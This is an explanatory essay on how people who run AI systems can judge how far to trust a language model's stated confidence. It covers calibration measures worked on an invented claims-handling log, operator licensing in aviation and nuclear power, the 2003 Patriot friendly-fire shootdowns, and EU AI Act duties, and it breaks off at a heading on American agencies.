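# Operator competency for AI systems: knowing a model's limits and how far to trust its stated confidence

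## What operator competency and model calibration mean

Operator competency for AI systems is the ability of the person running a system to decide which of its outputs to accept, which to check and which to reject. Crews in aviation and nuclear power have long faced this problem, because they have to know what their equipment can and cannot do. Operators of language models must also decide how far to trust the probability that a model can attach to its own answer.

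A claims handler at an insurance company asks a language model whether a household policy covers a burst pipe in a house that stood empty for six weeks. The model answers that it does, with a stated confidence of 95%. She has to decide whether to check the answer by reading the policy herself, which would take fifteen minutes while thirty more claims wait. If she wrongly promises payment, the mistake will cost the company money and upset the customer.

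To judge how far to trust the 95%, she needs to know how often the model has been right when it gave that figure. Suppose she and her colleagues have checked 200 of its earlier answers about policies and logged the results. The numbers are invented and round, but the measures researchers use can all be calculated from a log like this.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
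|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 120 | 96 | 24 | 80% |
| 75% | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 55% | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |
| All (mean 84%) | 200 | 141 | 59 | 70.5% |

If the stated 95% confidence were accurate, about 6 of the first 120 answers would have been wrong, but 24 were. In this office, answers given with 95% confidence have been right about 80% of the time. Whether one error in five is tolerable depends on how much harm an error does and how much effort a check takes.

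### The operator and what she has to know

The claims handler is the operator, the person who runs or supervises an AI system in use and can accept, check, override or stop its output. Lawyers and AI companies use the word differently. The EU's AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* web page, applies it to a provider, product manufacturer, deployer, authorised representative, importer or distributor. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) explains that this broad category lets the law set common provisions for all these actors while each role keeps its own obligations. An importer who has never used the system is therefore an operator. So is the insurance company, as a "deployer", the Act's word for a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority.

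The AI industry uses "operator" in yet another sense. *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines operators as the companies and individuals that access the model through its programming interface, typically to build a product. These operators often do not follow conversations as they happen. The person typing is the "user", though one person can be both. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* refers to developers and users instead. A rule that "operators must be trained" would therefore apply to an importer's compliance office, a software firm or a claims handler, depending on who read it. From here on, "operator" means the claims handler, except where a law or company document uses it in its own sense.

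Competency is the knowledge, skill and judgement a person shows when performing a task under stated conditions. Attending a course is weak evidence of it. The claims handler is competent with this model if, given a batch of its answers and the time she normally has, she accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones with few mistakes. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough independent checking, is a common way to fall short of it. She would also fall short if she distrusted every answer and reread every policy, because the company would then gain nothing from the model.

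The nearest term in Article 3 is "AI literacy", meaning the skills, knowledge and understanding that allow people to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, its risks and the harm it can cause. This partly overlaps with operator competency, but the definition doesn't specify any performance a person must demonstrate, and Article 3 doesn't define competency separately.

Much of an operator's competency is knowing where the model's limits lie. A limit is a boundary, in kinds of task or conditions of use, beyond which the outputs are not right often enough for the job or nobody has tested them. Engineers call the space inside this boundary the operating envelope. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and stresses that capability and reliability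 are separate. A modest system can be highly reliable inside its envelope, and may well be easier for an operator to run than a very capable but unreliable one.

"Reliability" has several meanings. Below, it means only the share of outputs that are right on a defined kind of task under defined conditions, which is 70.5% for the whole log. Rabanser and colleagues use the word more broadly. They measure reliability with twelve metrics, grouped under consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, which they designed to be independent of raw accuracy. Statisticians who study forecasts use "reliability" as the name of an error term, so lower values are better.

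Stated confidence is part of what Rabanser and colleagues call predictability. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) divides predictability into two properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration concerns whether the system is correct when it is confident, and discrimination concerns whether its confidence can separate successes from failures. A model can have one without the other.

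### How far the stated figure is from the results

Stated confidence is a model's own report, as a probability or in words, of how likely its answer is to be right. Researchers also call it verbalized confidence, and operators can get it just by asking the model. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Each question came with an instruction to state confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, with 50 for a coin flip and 25 for a random guess among four options.

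A model also produces other signals of confidence, such as the probabilities it computes for each piece of text in its answer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns that these signals are not interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on another. The operator sees only the text, so she has to work with the stated figure.

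A model is calibrated if 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, and likewise at every other confidence level. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call this a population-level property. Checking it requires a collection of answers. The answer about the burst pipe is either right or wrong, and neither result would show whether the 95% was well judged.

The simplest measure is the calibration gap. Write p for the confidence stated with an answer, and let y be 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Over n answers,

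Calibration gap = (1/n) Σ (p − y)

The gap is the model's mean stated confidence minus the share of its answers that are right. In the log, mean confidence is (120 × 0.95 + 50 × 0.75 + 30 × 0.55) / 200 = 0.84 and the share right is 0.705, so the gap is 0.135. A positive gap means the model is overconfident, and a negative gap means it is underconfident.

The trouble with a signed average is that opposite errors cancel. ffrench-Constant and colleagues met both signs in a single model: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on questions about physical space and on recall of exact words from books, and slightly underconfident on questions that nobody could answer without having been there. The expected calibration error, or ECE, avoids some of the cancelling. It sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the size of the gap in each group without its sign, and averages the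 groups by weight:

ECE = Σ (nₖ / n) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of answers in group k, aₖ is the share of them that were right, and cₖ is their mean stated confidence. For the log, this gives 0.60 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.135.

The ECE equals the calibration gap here because the model is overconfident in all three groups, so no errors cancel out. If the model had been underconfident at 55%, the ECE would have been larger than the gap.

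ECE depends on how the analyst groups the answers, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group still cancel out. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) scored one confidence signal on 842 questions and got an ECE of 0.034 with ten groups and 0.050 with fifteen. An ECE reported without its grouping is therefore hard to interpret, and a small difference between two models' ECEs may not reflect a real difference in calibration.

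The Brier score needs no groups. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p − y)²

A right answer at 95% adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the sum, and a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The sum for all 200 answers in the log is 42.6, an average of 0.213 per answer. The 24 wrong answers at 95% make up 12% of the answers but add 21.66, slightly more than half of the sum.

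Statisticians like this score because squaring the error gives a model its lowest average score, which is the best one, when it reports its true chance of being right. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule, and ECE is not one. Suppose the true chance is 80%. A model that reports p has an expected score of 0.8 × (1 − p)² + 0.2 × p², which is lowest at p = 0.8, where it equals 0.16. Reporting 0.95 raises it to 0.1825.

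A better Brier score can also go with much lower accuracy. Someone who guesses at random on four-choice questions and reports 25% each time scores 0.1875, a baseline that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use. That is lower, and therefore better, than the log's 0.213, although the guesser is right a quarter of the time and the model 70.5% of the time. The score depends heavily on how predictable the outcomes are, and a run of mostly wrong answers is fairly predictable. Brier scores should therefore be compared only on the same questions, and even then they combine accuracy with calibration. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but Gemini was right more often (82.7% of the time, against 76.0%) and Claude was better calibrated (an ECE of 0.069, against 0.086).

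All of these measures assume that answers have been graded correctly, but the person or program grading them makes mistakes too. Ghosh and colleagues had people audit 200 automatically graded answers and found 5 errors. In each case, the grader had rejected a correct mathematical answer because of its formatting. The measures also count every wrong answer equally, no matter how serious its consequences are. Most failures of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions) are benign and a few are catastrophic, according to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, but the log has no column to distinguish a mistaken payment of £200 from one of £200,000.

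### Whether confidence separates right from wrong

Suppose the claims handler has time to check 30 of the 200 answers. To focus on the errors, she needs the wrong answers to have lower stated confidence than the right ones. How high or low the confidence figures are overall hardly matters for this purpose.

The usual measure of this is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

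The log has 141 right answers and 59 wrong ones, which makes 8,319 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher figure in 3,810 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 1,380, and 3,129 are ties. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (3,810 + 1,564.5) / 8,319, or about 0.65.

Models that state confidence in round numbers produce many ties. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print credits only pairs in which the right answer has strictly higher confidence than the wrong one. It is equivalent to AUROC only when no two confidence figures tie, although they describe the two as equivalent. Applied to the log as printed, the formula gives 0.46, which is worse than chance, even though the model does somewhat better than chance.

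A second model that gave the same 200 answers with 70.5% confidence in each would score better than the first on both ECE and Brier score, but its confidence figures wouldn't help the claims handler choose which answers to check. It would be right 70.5% of the time, so its ECE would be zero. Its Brier score would be 0.705 × 0.295 = 0.208, slightly better than the first model's 0.213. If she checked 30 of its answers at random, she could expect to find about 9 errors, whereas she would find 15 by checking the 30 answers that the first model marked 55%.

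How can the more useful model score worse? The Brier score breaks down into three parts, by a method that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Calibration error is the weighted average of the squared gap in each group, which is 0.0195 for the log. Resolution measures how far the groups' results spread around the overall share right, which is 0.0145. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who knows only the overall share, which is 0.2080. The constant report has no calibration error and no resolution, so it also scores 0.2080. The first model improves on that score by 0.0145 by separating its answers, but worsens it by 0.0195 by exaggerating.

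Exaggerated confidence is the easier of the two defects to correct. If the office reads 95% as 80%, 75% as 60% and 55% as 50%, the answers stay in the same order of confidence and the percentages match how often the answers are correct.

| Report on the same 200 answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated: 95%, 75%, 55% | 0.135 | 0.213 | 0.65 |
| Constant 70.5% | 0 | 0.208 | 0.50 |
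| Corrected: 80%, 60%, 50% | 0 | 0.194 | 0.65 |

The last row slightly overstates how well the correction works, because the correction was derived from the same answers used to score it. It would fit new answers less well. An operator with a decent log can still correct confidence that is too high, but if a model states the same confidence for every answer, relabelling that number cannot show which answers are more likely to be right.

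Something close to the constant report appears in real measurements. Ghosh and colleagues compared the stated confidence of Qwen2.5 models with a behavioural signal, how far ten answers to the same question agreed. On the 842 questions for which they had both signals, the models were right about 28% of the time. Stated confidence, once calibrated, had the better ECE, 0.037 against 0.070, mostly because it stayed near that base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never rose above 50%. The agreement signal had twice the resolution and the better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171. Stated confidence still carried some information, since a constant report at the base rate would have had a Brier score of about 0.202. But anyone who chose between the two signals by ECE would have picked the one that sorts answers less well. The models had at most 7 billion parameters,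 so the figures are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026, but ECE can mislead in this way whatever the model's size.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense know about this weakness of ECE but still judge AUROC less useful for deployment, because it ignores whether stated confidence matches actual accuracy. That is fair if software will act on a stated confidence of 0.95. It seems wrong for a person with a queue of answers and limited time to check them, who first needs to know which ones to check. She also needs the confidence level to be accurate when she decides whether an answer is safe to send unchecked.

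### Why calibration belongs to a model on a kind of task

So far we have treated all 200 answers in the log as one kind of work. Suppose instead that the 120 answers with a stated confidence of 95% covered two kinds. Eighty were about standard household policies, and 76 of those were right. The other 40 were about old commercial policies full of special clauses, and only 20 of those were right. Overall accuracy is still 80% (96 out of 120), but it is 95% on household policies, exactly as stated, and 50% on commercial ones. The claims handler therefore has more reason to trust the answer about the burst pipe, a household matter, than the full log suggested, and far less reason to trust an answer about the next commercial claim.

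Published measurements show splits of this kind within single models. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) measured how much the same model's stated confidence needs correcting on two sets of questions: ARC, which consists of school science questions, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are written to mislead. The correction is a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the stated confidence unchanged, and higher values make it less extreme. One 7-billion-parameter model needed 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. In the usual two-outcome form, which divides the log-odds by the temperature, a stated 95% would stay at about 95% on ARC and drop to about 58% on TruthfulQA.

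The same paper attributes this to stated confidence that changes little. The median was between 80% and 100% for every model on every set, whatever the accuracy. If stated confidence stays about the same while accuracy varies by task, calibration will look good where accuracy happens to be close to that confidence and bad elsewhere. The larger models in the study were better calibrated because their accuracy had risen towards a fixed level of confidence, not because they hedged more.

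Two other papers at least partly fit this account. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that overconfidence varied by question set and grew as questions got harder. The models were consistently underconfident on two sets where they did very well, one of science questions and one of school English. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined a model after training that rewarded accurate confidence. Its stated confidence fell on harder problems, but by much less than it should have. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics problems, its success rate dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%.

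For this reason, a single published calibration score would not help the claims handler much, and she usually can't find one anyway. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

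A calibration score depends on the mix of questions used to compute it. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) describes one model's results in six subject areas, all with the same form of question. Accuracy was near-perfect on languages and rivers but much lower on regions and awards. A pooled average would let the easy areas hide poor calibration in the hard ones, so the paper gives each area equal weight. This makes the benchmark fairer, but an operator can do better by weighting each area by its share of her own work.

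A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Ghosh and colleagues asked the same models for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing under a stated scoring rule. They had decided in advance that the formats should correlate at 0.60 or better if they measured one stable thing. The three correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. If the office changes its prompt template, it should not assume the old log still applies.

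Operators should not assume that a model's confidence remains as reliable when the supplier changes the model. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence methods across successive training stages of open models, with a separate comparison on questions that one stage answered correctly and another did not. For one model, on trivia questions, a method based on repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.886 over the full set, close to the 0.890 of a reference method trained on the later stages. On the questions where the stages differed, the scores were 0.760 and 0.825. A method can apparently rank answers well overall by detecting which questions are generally hard, without tracking what the current version knows. The experiment used unfinished models and did not test the confidence that a model states without special training,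 so applying the result to commercial updates is an inference, though a modest one.

Requalification addresses this problem by testing an operator again after a set time or after the system has changed. This requires a fresh log, since there is otherwise nothing to test her against. A short log is enough to reveal miscalibration as large as that in the invented log. Out of forty new answers given at 95% confidence, about 2 should be wrong if the stated confidence is accurate, and about 8 if the old pattern persists.

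## How aviation, nuclear power and air defence test what operators know

Aviation and nuclear power requalify their operators on a schedule, and both tie the qualification to a particular machine. The US Army had also certified the Patriot missile crews that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but their training had left out a kind of error that the Army had already seen in trials.

### What pilots have to show

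The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets standards for civil aviation, defines competency in its *Procedures for Air Navigation Services — Training* (2020) as a dimension of human performance "used to reliably predict successful performance on the job". People show it through behaviour that draws on knowledge, skills and attitudes to carry out tasks under specified conditions. ICAO's older definition, which Brazil's aviation agency, ANAC, reproduces in its glossary entry for *competency*, was the combination of skills, knowledge and attitudes that a task requires. In slides presenting the new wording, ICAO mentioned a need to measure total performance and not just single tasks.

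If competency is defined as something that predicts later performance, the test itself can be shown to be invalid. If claims handlers who score well later accept as many wrong AI answers as those who score badly, the test hasn't measured competency, even if its questions look sensible.

ICAO calls its method competency-based training and assessment. A training organisation starts from a list of competencies for a role, such as communication for an air traffic controller, and breaks each one down into behaviours an assessor can see. It adapts the list to its own setting and, for each behaviour, states the conditions under which the trainee must show it and the level that counts as acceptable. Assessors watch the trainee several times in several contexts and judge the performance against that fixed level, never against other trainees. A trainee passes only by showing all the competencies together.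 ICAO also wants assessors' judgements to be "calibrated", meaning that different assessors should give the same performance the same grade.

A rating is an authorisation on a pilot's licence that sets out special conditions, privileges or limitations, and a type rating covers one type of aircraft. An experienced Airbus A320 captain needs another type rating before flying a Boeing 737. ICAO assumes that pilots use the same set of competencies throughout their careers, to different degrees, so the captain doesn't start from nothing. For the new rating, the captain learns how the 737 behaves, including when something goes wrong.

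Pilots' knowledge of limits got more attention after a run of fatal accidents. Loss of control in flight was the leading cause of deaths in commercial aviation between 2006 and 2010. Studies found that poor training had contributed to most accidents involving an "upset", in which an aeroplane leaves its normal range of attitude or speed. Pilots could fly for years without meeting an upset, so they couldn't count on ordinary experience to teach them how to handle one. In 2014 ICAO introduced training in preventing upsets and recovering from them, which pilots now do in a simulator as part of a type rating.

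ICAO's training procedures are recommendations that take effect only where states enforce them. The rules for American reactor operators are binding and describe in more detail what the tests cover.

### How the United States licenses reactor operators

The US rules for licensing nuclear reactor operators are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Operators' Licenses* (1987), better known as 10 CFR Part 55 and amended many times since. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues the licences. Part 55 defines an "operator" as someone licensed to manipulate a reactor's controls, and a senior operator may also direct other operators.

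Part 55 describes a "systems approach to training" with five elements. The plant's owner analyses the job, derives learning objectives from the analysis, and builds the training on those objectives. Instructors check during the course that trainees have mastered them, and the owner later revises the course according to how its graduates perform at work. Exam content comes partly from the same objectives, so a question should trace back to something an operator does. It also comes from the plant's safety analysis and from Licensee Event Reports, in which plants report incidents to the NRC, so a question can be based on a real incident.

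Before the exams, a trainee reactor operator must have carried out, on the plant or a simulator, at least five significant control manipulations that affect power level or reactivity (which governs whether the chain reaction grows or dies away). The written exam samples from 14 topics. Many concern normal equipment and procedures, but the list also includes operating limitations and the failure modes of control and safety systems. Senior operators are tested on seven more topics, including the plant's operating limits "and their bases", so they must know the reason for each limit as well as its value.

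The operating test has two parts, a walk through the plant and a session normally held on a simulator. Candidates must recognise and respond to alarms, operate the controls in normal, abnormal and emergency situations, and work within the control-room team without breaching the plant's licence. When the NRC (1998) let plant owners draft their own exams, subject to its approval, it continued to conduct and grade both parts of the operating test. That seems wise, since an owner short of staff has a reason to pass people. Candidates who fail can reapply after two months the first time, six months the second time, and two years each time after that.

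A simulator modelled on the plant must also respond to an operator's actions as the plant would, in accidents as well as in normal running. If trainees use it for their five manipulations, its physics must match the most recent load of fuel in the reactor. The owner must keep testing the simulator against expected plant behaviour, correct discrepancies, and show the NRC any failures it hasn't yet fixed.

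A licence covers one facility and only the controls it specifies. To keep it active, a power reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. The licence expires after six years.

Requalification runs in cycles of up to two years, with a comprehensive written exam and an operating test every year. Part 55 lists 27 manipulations and plant events for operators to practise where they apply to the plant, 12 of them every year and the rest every two years. Six are routine operations such as starting up and shutting down. The other 21 are faults or emergencies, including a loss of coolant, control rods that will not move, and a malfunction of an automatic control system. They also include a failure of the nuclear instruments, so operators practise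 for wrong readings. An owner may replace the list with its own programme if the NRC approves it and it follows the systems approach.

The Code of Federal Regulations requires reactor operators to know about changes to the plant's design, procedures and licence, but a design change doesn't by itself trigger a new test. The next annual test has to catch any misunderstanding. That is a reasonable risk for a reactor, because the owner plans the changes in advance.

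A regulation doesn't show how much safer its requirements make a plant. The Patriot case is useful here because several reviewers later investigated what the crews had known.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air and its software classifies them. In semi-automatic mode the crew must authorise a launch, while in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it.

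On the night of 22–23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, as The Register (2004) reported from the British accident summary. On 2 April two Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died in the two incidents.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Army's study of the human causes. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that the software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide. His two accounts of the F/A-18 differ, but in both the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. In 2007 he wrote that the software had mistaken the jet itself for the missile. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, attributes the alarm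 to radar interference, which produced a false track. The interceptor found no missile at the end of the track and homed in on the jet.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles and some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The system shot down two of those aircraft. A crew deciding whether to fire needs to know the share of launches that targeted a real missile, rather than the shootdown rate of about one in 20,000 flights, which makes the system sound very safe. That share was nine out of eleven, or 82%, which is close to the record of the claims handler's model, which is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence.

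The two figures differ because there were so many friendly aircraft and so few missiles. If Patriot had engaged 900 enemy missiles and made the same two mistakes, about 0.2% of its launches would have been wrong. The Board similarly says that largely automatic operation, with crews who trusted the software, was designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to the war in Iraq. Whether Patriot was operating within its limits depended on what else was in the sky, and the crews' training did little to help them judge that.

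Repeated operational tests had shown that Patriot's software sometimes misclassified aircraft. Hawley found that this information never reached operator training or the crews' procedures. The developers kept looking for technical fixes, and users went on believing that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. The Army regarded Patriot as a success in the 1991 Gulf War, and afterwards the units' culture came to emphasise "trusting the system without question". The Army also reduced crews' training and experience in those years. An Army board of inquiry criticised the remaining training for "rote drills", which crews could perform well without learning when to doubt a classification. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), skills for following other air traffic had also decayed because of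 a twelve-year focus on ballistic missiles.

Training was one cause among several, and better-trained crews might still have fired. The Board's first complaint was about the radio system by which aircraft identify themselves as friendly, which performed very badly in the war, as it had in many exercises. Its second was about poor communication between air-defence units, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Register reports that the British inquiry linked the loss of the Tornado to a failure of the aircraft's own identification system and to a crew that lacked equipment that could have helped. Hawley had some stake in a diagnosis that stressed training and automation, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. But the Board also concluded that crews had learned to trust the software, and listed this as the third shortfall.

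The second shootdown involved a safeguard introduced only days earlier, after the Tornado was lost. Units had begun keeping their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before the system fired. When the false missile appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. The units below him were in automatic mode, so under the new procedure his order caused a launcher to fire as soon as it was ready. According to Hawley, he either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

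An Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight and that the crews had done what they were trained to do. I doubt the reprimand would have helped the next director, who would have faced the same standby rule and the same ten seconds or so.

The reviews recommended broadly similar remedies. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over major decisions, with new software, displays and training to support it. In a passage Hawley quotes from its longer report, the board called for training on confusing scenarios that contain "unbriefed surprises". Hawley's team recommended rethinking the operators' role and building more expert crews. But more human control can slow the response. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, and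 Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that to work.

The Army changed its training, and crews now practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn to query the system about its classifications. But in 2005 and 2006, Hawley's team followed a unit preparing to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives, and conditions like those that led to the shootdowns still occurred during the test. In 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents continued in tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

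By then he doubted that training could ever be enough. People are poor at watching a system that is nearly always right and stepping in at the right moment, and he called reliable supervision of a complex automated system an unreasonable expectation in many respects. *Machine Failing* (2024) examines earlier causes, namely flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software, and uses the Patriot shootdowns as one of its four cases. If that is right, a competency test must also be able to show when the job is impossible as designed. If most well-trained candidates fail, the employer should change the system or the job before changing the training.

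### Which parts carry over to a language model

A competency regime of this kind has six parts: task analysis, defined operating limits, practice with failures, a performance test, a minimum amount of recent experience, and retesting after the system changes. Nearly all of them are harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, some much more so than others.

Task analysis is impractical for "using a language model", which could mean anything from drafting a letter to checking a contract, but it is manageable for the claims desk. Someone can list the kinds of policy the claims handler deals with, what she does with the model's answer, and the consequences of a mistake. Her qualification would then cover household claims with this model rather than AI in general, much as a reactor licence covers one plant and specified controls.

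The performance test works well for operators of AI systems, because an assessor can watch an operator accept or reject answers already known to be right or wrong. The answers should cover several kinds of claim, for the same reason that ICAO wants observations in several contexts.

Operating limits are much harder to establish for a language model. A reactor's limits come from its design and safety analysis, and senior operators can learn the reasons for them. No supplier can provide a complete list of the ways a language model fails, so the office has to find the limits by measurement. Hawley expects users of any newly automated system to go through a similar period of working out what it can really do and building trust case by case.

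However, measuring a limit doesn't reveal its basis. The claims handler might see from her log that the model does badly on old commercial policies, but not whether the cause is the special clauses, the age of the documents or something else. She therefore couldn't safely guess how the model would do on a new kind of policy.

Practice with failures has the same gap, because nobody can list a model's failures the way Part 55 lists 21 faults and emergencies. But unlike a reactor operator, the office can practise on the real system without endangering anyone. It can run the model on old claims, and it needs no simulator as long as it uses the same version and the same prompt. Its log contains 24 wrong answers that the model gave with 95% confidence. These make better practice than invented errors because they look just like the right answers beside them. No alarm goes off when a model is wrong,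 so the nearest exercise in Part 55 is the instrument failure, where the reading itself is at fault. Practice on past errors still doesn't cover new ones, and Hawley warns that simulators have a similar weakness with extreme situations. It takes experiments to show whether such practice changes how people rely on a model.

Someone who uses the model every day could easily meet a recent-experience requirement that counts shifts, as Part 55 does, without learning much about the model's errors. Daily use mostly gives her practice at accepting answers. If the model were right 98% of the time, she would see one wrong answer in fifty, and Hawley blames long successful runs for complacency. As the model improves, her ordinary work teaches her less about its errors, so the office has to do more to deliberately show her known errors.

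The older regimes help least with retesting after a change. A reactor's owner decides when to alter the plant, but a software supplier may change a hosted model on its own schedule. Patriot changed more slowly, over some 25 years, and its training still fell behind as crews gradually went from operating the system to supervising its automation. The US Navy had similar trouble with the destroyer *John McCain*, which hit a tanker in 2017. In its own review, quoted in *Machine Failing*, the Navy complained that designers tend to add automation without considering its effect on people trained on the older equipment.

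A two-year retest cycle would be useless for the claims desk if the model changed every few months. The desk has to retest operators on each new version, so the amount of work depends on how often the supplier changes the model. Checking forty fresh answers at fifteen minutes each takes ten hours for one kind of claim, before any operator sits a test. An office that can't spare that time for every update could ask the supplier to keep the old version available for longer, or use the model for fewer kinds of claim.

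## What current rules require of people who run AI systems

The EU's AI Act does not require the claims desk to test or retest its staff. The Act's stricter duties on human oversight apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, which lists most of the high-risk uses, includes insurance only where AI assesses risk or sets prices for life or health cover, so a model that answers questions about burst pipes probably falls outside it. The insurer must still comply with Article 4, on AI literacy, which applies to providers and deployers in every sector.

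### Europe's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act originally required companies to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy among the people who use AI for them. Since Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 came into force on 27 July 2026, companies must instead take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", and they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the old and new wording together.

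The old duty was also mild, since a company that had tried its best could hardly have broken it. But it called for "sufficient" literacy, so a company had to decide what its staff needed that literacy for, set a level, and check who had reached it. Companies no longer have to do this, so the claims handler's employer can probably comply by offering her a suitable course, even if she afterwards accepts every answer the model gives.

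Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, takes much the same view. According to its *AI literacy* page, companies need no certificate, standardised course or AI officer to comply with Article 4. The agency recommends recording what training they gave, how long it lasted and who took part, which is largely a record of attendance. It also recommends regularly evaluating whether the training met its objectives, and giving refresher courses when the systems change.

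The agency also warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if someone comes to harm. This gives employers a reason to do more than the minimum. A court dealing with a wrongly refused claim might ask what the handler knew about the model, even though the AI Act sets no required level of AI literacy.

### What the EU will require for high-risk systems

If the same insurer used a model to assess applicants for health cover, the system would be high-risk and three more articles would apply. They start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The amending law postponed these dates from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively.

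Article 13 requires providers to supply instructions for use with their systems. These must state the level of accuracy that deployers can expect, the metrics behind it, and known circumstances that could affect it. This is the closest the Act comes to giving operators a measured error rate, but the figure comes from the provider's own tests, whose mix of cases may be quite different from the insurer's. Article 13 also does not specifically require providers to report calibration, so the insurer might still not know how often the system is right when it states 95% confidence.

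Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". They must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and "remain aware" of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely.

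Most of this is close to what the claims handler needs. But the duty falls on the provider, who has to make oversight possible and doesn't have to show that anyone does it well. A clear screen and a good manual could satisfy much of the list. An overseer could also be aware of automation bias and still miss the same errors as everyone else.

For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for police, migration, border and asylum work. The second check adds less if both people tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, they will both confirm only 4% of false matches, but if the same lookalikes fool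 them both, the figure stays at 20%. The article doesn't require anyone to check whether their errors are independent.

Article 26 covers the deployer, here the insurer. Its second paragraph, as printed on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". It is welcome that the article lists competence separately from training, since this suggests that a course alone isn't enough. But the article doesn't define "necessary" or require an exam, pass mark or retest.

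Two other parts of Article 26 could help an employer who wanted an operator test. Deployers must keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. If someone marked which of the logged outputs had proved right, the insurer would have the kind of record that the claims desk uses. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use, and Article 14 lets providers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out. A provider could therefore include an operator test in its instructions, and the deployer would probably have to run it. But few providers have an obvious reason to do this, because it would make their product harder to adopt.

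### What American agencies have to do

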